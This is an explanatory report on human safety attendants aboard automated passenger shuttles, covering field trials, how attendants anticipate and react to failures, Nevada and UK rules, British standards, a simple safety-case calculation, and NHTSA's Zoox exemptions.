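The Detroit trial carried older and disabled people to a medical centre. Besides watching the road, its attendants helped passengers up a long ramp and fastened wheelchairs with hooks that passengers found hard to reach, especially the hooks behind them. Most of this work happens at stops, where it does not interfere with supervision as long as the shuttle cannot leave until the attendant is ready. Helping a passenger while the shuttle is moving can interfere with supervision. At HEAT, attendants usually worked in pairs, with one driving and the other looking after passengers.

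The Linköping attendants looked at their phones 3 percent of the time overall, but about 10 percent of the time when approaching one bus stop, evidently because that moment seemed quiet. Some of their work involved the phone, but Ahlström and colleagues thought that work should have waited, because the attendants needed to check for people and traffic at the stop. They did not look behind on roughly 85 percent of approaches.

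Tiredness was less of a problem than the work suggests. Over two months in 2023, the attendants slept less than six hours before 27 percent of their shifts, but they rated themselves sleepy before or after only about 1 percent. In a separate test of a single shift, sleepiness rose by about one point on a nine-point scale over 50 minutes of driving. Ahlström and colleagues describe these attendants' situation as a best case. Their employer had picked them for their health and dedication, they could take short breaks when they needed them, and they spent two working days in five driving ordinary buses or trams. A RealLabHH attendant, by contrast, wanted more breaks because the possibility of having to intervene was constantly stressful.

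### Acting before the shuttle fails

Attendants can learn a route well enough to act before anything goes wrong, which is the best argument for having them. An attendant who slows the shuttle before a blind corner doesn't need fast reactions when a car appears. The Detroit attendants learned to expect trouble where steam rose from manholes, where cars blocked the lane and where the shuttle lost its satellite correction signal. They took over before reaching these places.

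*Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) found the same habit among six British safety drivers. They supervised an automated minibus with a normal driver's seat, first around Milton Park, a business park in Oxfordshire, and later on public roads to Didcot railway station. The bus tended to brake harshly at the entrance to an old power station, so one driver often took over just before reaching it. Bus drivers testing the collision warnings in Canada also braked early by instinct, although the instructions for measuring their reactions required them to wait.

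Takeover times are an incomplete way to judge attendants, because an experiment that surprises people doesn't measure how well they anticipate problems. A good attendant might be no faster than average in such a test and still have fewer emergencies.

Anticipation greatly shortens the stopping distance, which is about 14 metres at 18 km/h if the attendant takes 2 seconds to brake. Suppose that the attendant slows the shuttle to 9 km/h before a blind corner and keeps a hand on the stop button, cutting the delay to 1 second. With brakes that slow it at 3 m/s², the shuttle then needs

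2.5 × 1 + 2.5²/(2 × 3) ≈ 3.5 metres

The attendant gains more from this than from any realistic improvement in reaction time, and it costs passengers a few seconds.

However, the evidence on anticipation mostly concerns comfort, and there is much less evidence that it prevents collisions. The British drivers told Flower and colleagues that they took over early mainly to spare passengers hard braking and keep to the timetable. Hard braking can also injure passengers. In Detroit, a standing passenger suffered minor injuries in an emergency stop even though they were holding a support ring.

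Taking over also carries a risk when the attendant later hands control back. In Detroit, the attendant first had to bring the shuttle within 3 metres of its route and 10 degrees of the right direction. Sometimes the shuttle had lost track of its position without the attendant realising, and it then braked hard or turned sharply. In the worst case, it swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the attendant off the seat. So where possible, an attendant should slow the shuttle without leaving automated mode. If a takeover is necessary, the attendant should return control with the shuttle stationary on a clear stretch of road and a hand on the stop.

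### Failures that nobody has seen before

Attendants can anticipate a failure only if they have seen it, heard about it or can guess that it might happen. If a shuttle fails at a certain place on a fraction f of its laps, the chance that an attendant has seen it fail there after n laps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The Linköping shuttles completed about three laps an hour. In 22 laps, or about one shift, an attendant would have a 90 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs on 1 lap in 10. To have the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs on 1 lap in 1,000, the attendant would need about 2,300 laps, or nearly 770 hours of driving. So attendants quickly learn about common nuisances, but a rare and dangerous fault is likely to surprise them.

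Attendants learn about rare faults sooner if they share information. If eight attendants report every fault to one another, each needs to drive only about 96 hours before one of them has probably seen the 1-in-1,000 fault. The manufacturer can also help by explaining the cause. A HEAT attendant complained that the manufacturer's responses to incidents never reached the staff, who wanted to know why an error had happened and how to avoid it. At Milton Park, engineers from the company that automated the bus were often aboard, and drivers found talking to them very useful. When drivers reported that touching the override icons in the wrong order could cause harsh braking, the company corrected the problem.

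As engineers correct familiar faults, a larger share of the remaining faults are new to attendants. Suppose a shuttle has 100 dangerous faults a year, 80 of them familiar, and attendants prevent harm in 95 percent of the familiar faults and 40 percent of the new ones. They then fail 16 times, 4 times with familiar faults and 12 times with new ones. If engineers eliminate 60 of the familiar faults, attendants still fail 13 times, but out of 40 faults instead of 100. These numbers are invented, but they show why attendants may seem less effective as the automation improves, even though they are doing the job equally well.

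Experience can even delay a response. The British drivers initially took over "for every small reason", but later gave the bus more time to correct itself. This was usually sensible, since the bus often passed close to the kerb without touching it. One day it mounted the kerb at a roundabout. The driver thought it shouldn't be doing that but did not take over immediately, because he was used to the bus correcting itself.

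Some new failures leave attendants very little time to react anyway. In Detroit, the shuttle braked correctly for a traffic cone lying on the road, then apparently stopped detecting it at close range, moved off and crushed it. An attendant who had just watched the shuttle stop for the cone would reasonably assume that it was still detecting it. Ahlström and colleagues relay accounts from Linköping of shuttles passing red lights and hitting obstacles hard enough to dislodge their sensors. They conclude that the shuttles still needed supervision, and that sometimes the supervisor did not step in. Both conclusions are fair, although the accounts are anecdotal and don't show how often such incidents happened.

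Route knowledge still helps with some new failures, because attendants can recognise a dangerous place without knowing what will go wrong there. One Detroit attendant was turning right beside a construction wall when a car appeared from behind it. He could not have predicted the car, but anyone could see that the wall hid the road. Slowing down at every such place protects against a hidden car, a cyclist or a sensor fault, but not against a sudden swerve on an open, familiar street.

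The company could also set a rule for the kerb incident, telling drivers how close to the kerb the bus normally passes and requiring them to take over whenever it comes closer. Drivers would then not have to decide, while the bus is still moving, whether it is about to correct itself.

### Driving skills that fade

People who rarely drive may become worse at it. Flower and colleagues summarise an earlier review of the aptitudes needed to supervise an automated bus. Any bus driver needs many of these, such as concentration and calm. The new ones include regaining control quickly, switching confidently between modes, trusting the automation to the right degree and keeping up rarely used driving skills. Fox and Martelaro also name fading skill as a risk, but neither study measured it.

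The attendants studied so far have had some protection against losing their driving skills. The British drivers typically spent two days a week on the automated bus, and the Linköping attendants regularly drove buses or trams. A full-time attendant would get much less practice. At RealLabHH, manual driving took up less than 4 minutes of each hour, and that time may fall further as the automation improves.

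Driving a city bus keeps up some of the necessary skills, such as judging gaps and using mirrors, but it does not help an attendant find the right button on a game controller. Habits from ordinary driving may get in the way. The British drivers were better off because they could take control with the pedals and wheel they used every day. Their trainer said "most people's natural reaction is the correct one". This is a strong argument for giving attendants a brake pedal, even on a shuttle steered by joystick.

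Some attendants need to rehearse taking control. Before each shift, they could make an emergency stop from normal speed in the depot, release it and reverse a few metres. This would take a couple of minutes, keep the movements familiar and test the brakes, but attendants would get no practice at noticing a hazard because they would know the exercise was coming.

### Counting the emergencies that attendants prevent

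The number of interventions is a poor measure of how many collisions attendants prevent, and the studies of Hamburg, Linköping, Detroit and Milton Park include no count of prevented collisions. Flower and colleagues report that both British services ran without safety incidents or near misses. The drivers may have prevented collisions, or the services may never have come close to one.

Companies collect some of the necessary information. In the presentation *Human Actions Tracking* (Fridberg, 2022), the shuttle operator Holo describes logging what its attendants did over six full shifts. Holo separated planned manual actions from the rest and recorded the causes of manual driving, and it calls the logging "a very manual process". Six shifts are enough to learn what attendants usually do, but far too few to study rare emergencies.

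A useful count of interventions would include only those that kept the shuttle from hitting something or hurting someone. Engineers could test this by replaying the recorded sensor data through the software and simulating what it would have done without the attendant. The result would depend on how other people were likely to behave, since a cyclist may swerve if the shuttle doesn't brake. The company would also have to count the emergencies in which the attendant did nothing or acted too late, because whether 20 prevented collisions is a good record depends on whether there were 21 emergencies or 200.

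Early takeovers are the hardest to assess because the attendant acts before there is any sign of a fault. If an attendant takes over 50 metres before a junction, the log does not show whether the shuttle would have failed there. The company could find out by closing the road and running the shuttle through the junction repeatedly at low speed, without passengers, with the attendant intervening only to prevent a collision. If the shuttle fails once in 20 passes, the takeovers are worthwhile, but after 500 passes without trouble the attendant can probably stop taking over there, at least until the next software update.

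## What laws and standards require of an attendant

A rule about attendants can require a company to put a person aboard, to give that person the means to intervene, or to prove in a timed test that they intervene soon enough. A company can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. The Las Vegas attendant was aboard but could not quickly take control, and the safety driver in Tempe could have braked but was looking at her phone. Nevada's statute covers the first two requirements but not a timed test. The same was true of the 2023 edition of the UK's code for trials.

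### Nevada's seated operator

Nevada's law on autonomous vehicles, *Chapter 482A*, requires a human operator to be "seated" where they can take "immediate manual control" and to be "capable" of taking it if the automation fails or another emergency arises. The Legislature passed this rule in 2013, and it was still in the April 2026 edition of the statute.

Nevada Legislature's *AB69* (2017) added an exception that allows a vehicle designed for Level 4 or 5 to run with nobody aboard if it can reach a minimal risk condition when its automation fails.

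The exception therefore depends on the automation level the manufacturer designed the vehicle for, which may differ from how well it drives. EasyMile advertised its EZ10 shuttle as capable of Level 4, but researchers had to supervise it like a Level 2 vehicle. A shuttle like this might qualify to run empty in Nevada while still needing regular help.

Under today's law, Keolis's arrangements at the time of the 2017 collision would have fallen short if the Arma needed an operator, because the attendant was standing and the controller was in storage. If the Arma counted as Level 4 and could stop itself safely, Keolis could have run it without an attendant.

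The statute also requires less equipment to help an attendant on a Level 4 shuttle than an operator on a Level 3 vehicle. A Level 3 vehicle must have an easily accessible way to switch the automation off, an indicator that shows when the automation is driving, and an alert that tells the operator to take over after a failure. A Level 4 vehicle only has to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. That makes sense for an empty vehicle, but if a company relies on an attendant to catch the automation's mistakes, the attendant needs the switch and the indicator whatever the vehicle's level.

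A minimal risk condition does not cover every emergency. Nevada defines it as the vehicle's response to a failure that leaves the automation unable to drive. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the automation detects no failure and keeps driving as normal. Stopping also does not prevent every collision, since the Las Vegas shuttle had already stopped when the truck hit it.

Nevada's motor vehicle department has limited power to fill these gaps. It may make rules on how drivers are licensed and trained, but it may not "impose additional requirements" on testing or operation through its regulations. A timed test might be lawful as part of training, though a company could argue that it was an additional requirement. Cities may not impose their own requirements, but a city that sponsors a shuttle could presumably still ask for a test in its contract.

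The statute requires a company to show that it has $5 million of insurance, or an equivalent deposit or bond, before it tests on a public road. The company does not have to show how long its attendants take to stop the vehicle.

### "Ready, able, and willing" in the UK

The UK's code for road tests has shifted its focus from whether a driver is present towards whether one can take control. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *An updated driverless testing code for the UK recognises remote operators* (2021), the government's 2015 code called for a human driver to be present during tests, and the revised version recognised remote operators. Under the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), the driver or operator may be "in or out of the vehicle" but must be "ready, able, and willing to resume control".

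That wording comes from the November 2023 edition. The Department for Transport's web page for the code, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), records a revision on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", so the clauses on attendants may now read differently.

In the 2023 edition, the department distinguished between stopping a vehicle and controlling it. Off public roads, at speeds of up to 15 mph (24 km/h), the supervisor needed at least an emergency stop. On public roads, the supervisor had to be able to take control at all times and have a full view of the road ahead. This implies that a stop button alone is not enough on a public road, even for a slow shuttle. A policy like Keolis's in Las Vegas, which ruled out manual mode in emergencies, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

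The code was somewhat ambiguous about vehicles without a driver's seat. It defined a driver as someone able to control speed and direction, but expected a safety operator only to be able to "override the automated operation" at any time. A company could claim that pressing the emergency stop meets that requirement. The stricter reading, that an emergency stop alone is not enough, is more convincing because the special rule for places off the public road would otherwise have little purpose.

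Companies also had to ensure that the safety driver monitored both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, so that the driver could resume control even without an alert. This is the right duty for shuttles, because their most dangerous failures often trigger no alert. When the vehicle did alert the driver to take over, the code required "sufficient notice" but specified no number of seconds, so the company had to decide how much notice was sufficient.

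The department recommended only that companies "consider how to appropriately measure" demonstrated performance, so a company could have followed the advice without measuring it. The code also advised companies to monitor drivers for distraction.

A UK trial needs no permit, so no official has to approve the attendant's controls or training before the shuttle runs. After a crash, courts can consider a breach of the code when deciding who is liable.

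### What the recorders could show

The code's guidance on data partly makes up for the missing test. The department recommended that vehicles log the driving mode, steering and braking commands, use of the horn and the time of every intervention, at least 10 times a second. For incidents, it suggested at least 50 readings a second, from 30 seconds before to 15 seconds after.

At 18 km/h, a shuttle travels 50 centimetres between readings at the lower rate and 10 centimetres at the higher one. Both rates are precise enough to show whether an attendant took 1 second or 3 to respond. But if the sensors missed the hazard, their log does not show when it appeared, and an engineer has to find that moment on video. The department asked companies only to consider fitting cameras. Without them, a company can tell when the attendant pressed the control, but not how long after the hazard appeared.

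### What British standards add

The British Standards Institution (BSI) guide *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (PAS 1884) collects existing good practice for trials on public and private land. The subject that matters most to shuttles is how the driving task changes in vehicles with unconventional controls. According to the AI Standards Hub, the guide covers this, along with how companies select, train and monitor operators.

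PAS 1884 is a guide, not a certification scheme, and it does not endorse any training course. A company that follows it carefully will probably have better attendants, but following it does not prove that they have passed a test.

A separate standard, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), sets requirements for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The standard applies only where a person inside the vehicle continuously monitors it and "has the capability to intervene", so a company ought to establish that capability before writing the rest of the case. Calculation determines how far the case can rely on that person.

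### Counting the attendant in a safety case

Koopman and Osyk treat the attendant and the automation as one system. Part of the harm that this system causes is

H = λ·q

where H is the number of harmful events in a year, λ is the number of automation failures that would cause harm if nobody acted, and q is the probability that the attendant fails to prevent the harm. The product leaves out collisions that have nothing to do with the automation, and harm that the attendant causes.

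The answer depends on what counts as a failure. The Las Vegas shuttle did what Navya had programmed it to do, so a company that counts only faults would leave that collision out of the failure rate, λ. A safer definition includes any situation in which the automation's behaviour leads to harm unless somebody steps in.

Suppose a company runs ten shuttles for 3,000 hours each a year. A failure needing rescue happens once every 100 hours, or 300 times a year across the fleet, and attendants fail to rescue 1 percent of the time, so there are three harmful events a year. If engineers then make failures ten times rarer, harmful events will fall to 0.3 a year only if attendants still fail just 1 percent of the time.

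That expectation assumes q stays the same. The table compares it with a case where attendants become less reliable as failures become rarer. All the numbers are invented.

| Failures needing rescue per year | Share that attendants fail to rescue | Harmful events per year | Harmful events if the share stayed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 15% | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.03 |
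| 0.3 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.003 |

In the second row, the automation is ten times better than in the first, and the service is more dangerous. Failures fell by a factor of 10, but the share that attendants missed rose by a factor of 15. In general, better automation reduces harm only if

q₂/q₁ < λ₁/λ₂

where 1 marks the values before the improvement and 2 the values after it.

Koopman and Osyk reach the same conclusion without these numbers. They argue that human ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, so supervisors find it harder to assure safety as the automation matures. The vigilance decrement, complacency and the growing share of unfamiliar faults are all reasons to expect this.

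Some failures happen too fast for even an alert attendant to intervene. If 1 failure in 20 is a sudden swerve towards a nearby wall, q cannot fall below about 5 percent, because training and better controls help only with the other 19.

The danger is limited because q cannot exceed 1, which means harmful events can never outnumber failures. Once failures have fallen to three a year, the service is therefore at least as safe as it was at the start, even if no attendant ever intervenes. In this example, the automation has to become 100 times more reliable before the company can be sure of that. Until then, it cannot assume that each software update makes passengers safer.

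No published study seems to have measured how q changes for shuttle attendants, and the curve could be much flatter than the one in the table. The company should find out, because managers are most likely to relax supervision at the stage shown in the second row, when the automation looks mature and few people have seen it fail.

### Proving that attendants rescue

A company that writes 1 percent into its safety case needs evidence for it. If attendants succeed in all of n staged emergencies, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below

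1 − 0.05^(1/n)

It takes 299 successes in a row to show that q is below 1 percent, but only 29 to show that it is below 10 percent. A service with eight attendants could reach 29 if each handled about four emergencies.

Attendants on a test track expect an emergency after the first trial. A company could instead stage emergencies during ordinary shifts, months apart, on runs without passengers. For example, the shuttle could delay its automatic braking as it approached a soft dummy, then stop itself at the last moment if the attendant did not act.

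Planted emergencies also make emergencies more common for the attendant, and an attendant who expects a surprise every few months has a reason to keep watching. This may well be the trials' greatest benefit. But it means that a result from a service that runs them regularly may be too optimistic for one that ran them once and stopped, so the company should keep running them for as long as its safety case depends on the result.

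The safety case should then use only the figure the tests support. With 30 failures a year and a demonstrated limit of 10 percent, the company can claim no better than three harmful events a year. If that is too many, the company has to make the automation more reliable or run more tests.

Regulators also need better data. Nevada requires a report within 10 business days of a crash during testing that injures someone or causes more than $750 of damage. These reports include an attendant's failed attempts to prevent a crash but not the successful ones, so the state cannot calculate q from them.

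### Running with nobody aboard

A company can also design a vehicle to run without an attendant. No publicly available bus in the United States does so yet, according to *Official Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs): Transit Bus Automation Policy* (2026) from the Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which funds public transport. The closest American comparison is a robotaxi made by Zoox, which Amazon owns. It has no steering wheel or pedals, and Transport Topics' *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi* describes it as "akin to a shuttle".

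Like the Navya Arma, the Zoox vehicle does not meet all the federal safety standards, so it needs an exemption. NHTSA has long granted such exemptions for imported prototypes. From 2016 to 2024, it exempted 347 automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states, and NHTSA (2025) then made vehicles built in the United States eligible too.

In a letter of 4 August 2025, NHTSA (2025) allowed Zoox to give free demonstration rides in parts of California and Nevada. The conditions included

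- a trained remote assistant on duty who is always "attentive" and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over,
- a vehicle that can move out of the path of other vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles, in automated or manual mode,
- field staff available to go to any vehicle and move it,
- a horn that the automation or the remote assistant can sound at any time, audible from at least 200 feet (61 metres),
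- a seat belt at every seat, and
- training in emergencies and regular performance monitoring for remote and field staff.

Several of these conditions address problems that the Las Vegas attendant faced. He had no horn within reach, and his shuttle was not programmed to back away from an approaching truck. But the condition on movement requires only that the vehicle be able to get out of the way, and sets no time limit. If field staff have to travel to the vehicle, they will not arrive within 11 seconds.

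A remote assistant is a weak substitute for somebody watching the road. NHTSA initially let Zoox run up to 50 vehicles at once, and the published letter, which is partly redacted, shows no limit on how many each assistant may supervise. An assistant who looked at 50 vehicles in turn, for 5 seconds each, would take more than 4 minutes to check them all. The assistant can answer a passenger's call or help a stopped vehicle, but is unlikely to see a pedestrian the sensors have missed.

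NHTSA's reporting rules are consistent with that limited role. Zoox had to report any loss of connection longer than 15 seconds. A vehicle at 25 mph (40 km/h) travels about 168 metres in that time, so such a gap is tolerable only if the vehicle can drive safely without the assistant. Remote driving was allowed only for short jobs such as recovering or repositioning a vehicle.

NHTSA asked Zoox for much more information than Nevada does. Each month, the company had to report unplanned disengagements, unplanned help from people, attempts to reach a minimal risk condition and the miles each vehicle drove. NHTSA could use these figures to estimate how often the automation needs help, but someone would still have to judge which cases would otherwise have ended in harm.

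Zoox also had to report braking harder than 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²), or a lower threshold in some cases, depending on the vehicle's maximum braking. This threshold suits passengers in seat belts. On a shuttle with standing passengers, most dangerous stops would go unreported, because a rigid standing passenger topples at about 1.5 m/s².

The demonstration permission ended on 4 August 2026. By then, NHTSA (2026) had granted Zoox a broader exemption, which runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and, according to NHTSA's summary, covers parts of eight safety standards. The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Vimal (2026) reported that Zoox planned to start charging fares in Las Vegas in August 2026. The conditions for paid rides can differ from those in the 2025 letter. In a letter about such exemptions, NHTSA (2025) promised "tailored and progressive" oversight of how companies operate.

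### Why keep an attendant

The clearest legal reason to keep an attendant aboard an American shuttle is to help passengers, rather than to drive. Federal disability rules require transit staff to help passengers use ramps, lifts and wheelchair fastenings when necessary. The rules also apply to temporary pilot projects, whether or not they receive federal money. The Federal Transit Administration notes that engineers have developed automated fastenings, but thinks more research is needed to determine whether some of them meet the rules.

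This supports having a host, though not necessarily a supervisor, because someone who fastens a wheelchair at a stop does not need to watch for trucks while the shuttle is moving.

The safety argument for attendants is strongest on shuttles that fail often. In the table's first row, attendants prevent 297 harmful events a year, and no responsible company would run that service without them. Attendants can also move a stalled shuttle or check on passengers after a sudden stop, when field staff may still be on their way.

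Regulators can make the attendant's role more than nominal. In 2020, NHTSA let EasyMile carry passengers again under a plan that included monitoring attendants' performance. According to Mass Transit's *NHTSA approves EasyMile to resume passenger operations in the U.S* (2020), EasyMile presented the plan as a guideline for all automated shuttles imported into the country. As a modest next step, regulators could set a maximum response time for attendants and test it in unannounced, staged emergencies.

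### Why remove the role

As the automation improves, attendants prevent fewer harmful events, but they can still cause harm. In the last row of the table, they prevent 0.06 harmful events a year, or about one every 17 years. If their needless emergency stops injured one passenger every 10 years, the service would be safer without them. Attendants are also at risk themselves, as the critical injury to the attendant in Whitby showed.

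An attendant can also hide weak automation. A company can run a shuttle that fails every 100 hours because somebody is there to catch the failures. Without that person, nobody would approve the shuttle, and the company would have to slow it down, simplify the route or improve the sensors. These changes protect pedestrians more reliably than a person who has to react within 2 seconds. Elish's point about blame also applies, since without an attendant there is nobody aboard to take the blame when the automation fails.

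Removing attendants saves less than their wages, because remote assistants and field staff need to be paid and federal rules on commercial driving licences do not currently distinguish between a driver, a monitor and a remote operator. Most kinds of federal grant also require transit agencies to protect affected employees, which can include paid retraining and priority for re-employment.

A good safety record with attendants aboard is poor evidence that a company can do without them. Three harmful events a year could come from 3 failures that attendants always miss or from 300 failures of which they catch 297. Removing the attendants would change nothing in the first case but would cause 297 more harmful events a year in the second. The company has to show that the failure rate itself, λ, is acceptably low.

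NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced work on a rule that would drop the manual brake pedal requirement for vehicles designed to be driven only by automation. That is sensible for a vehicle that never relies on a person to brake, but a shuttle whose safety case depends on an attendant should not qualify.
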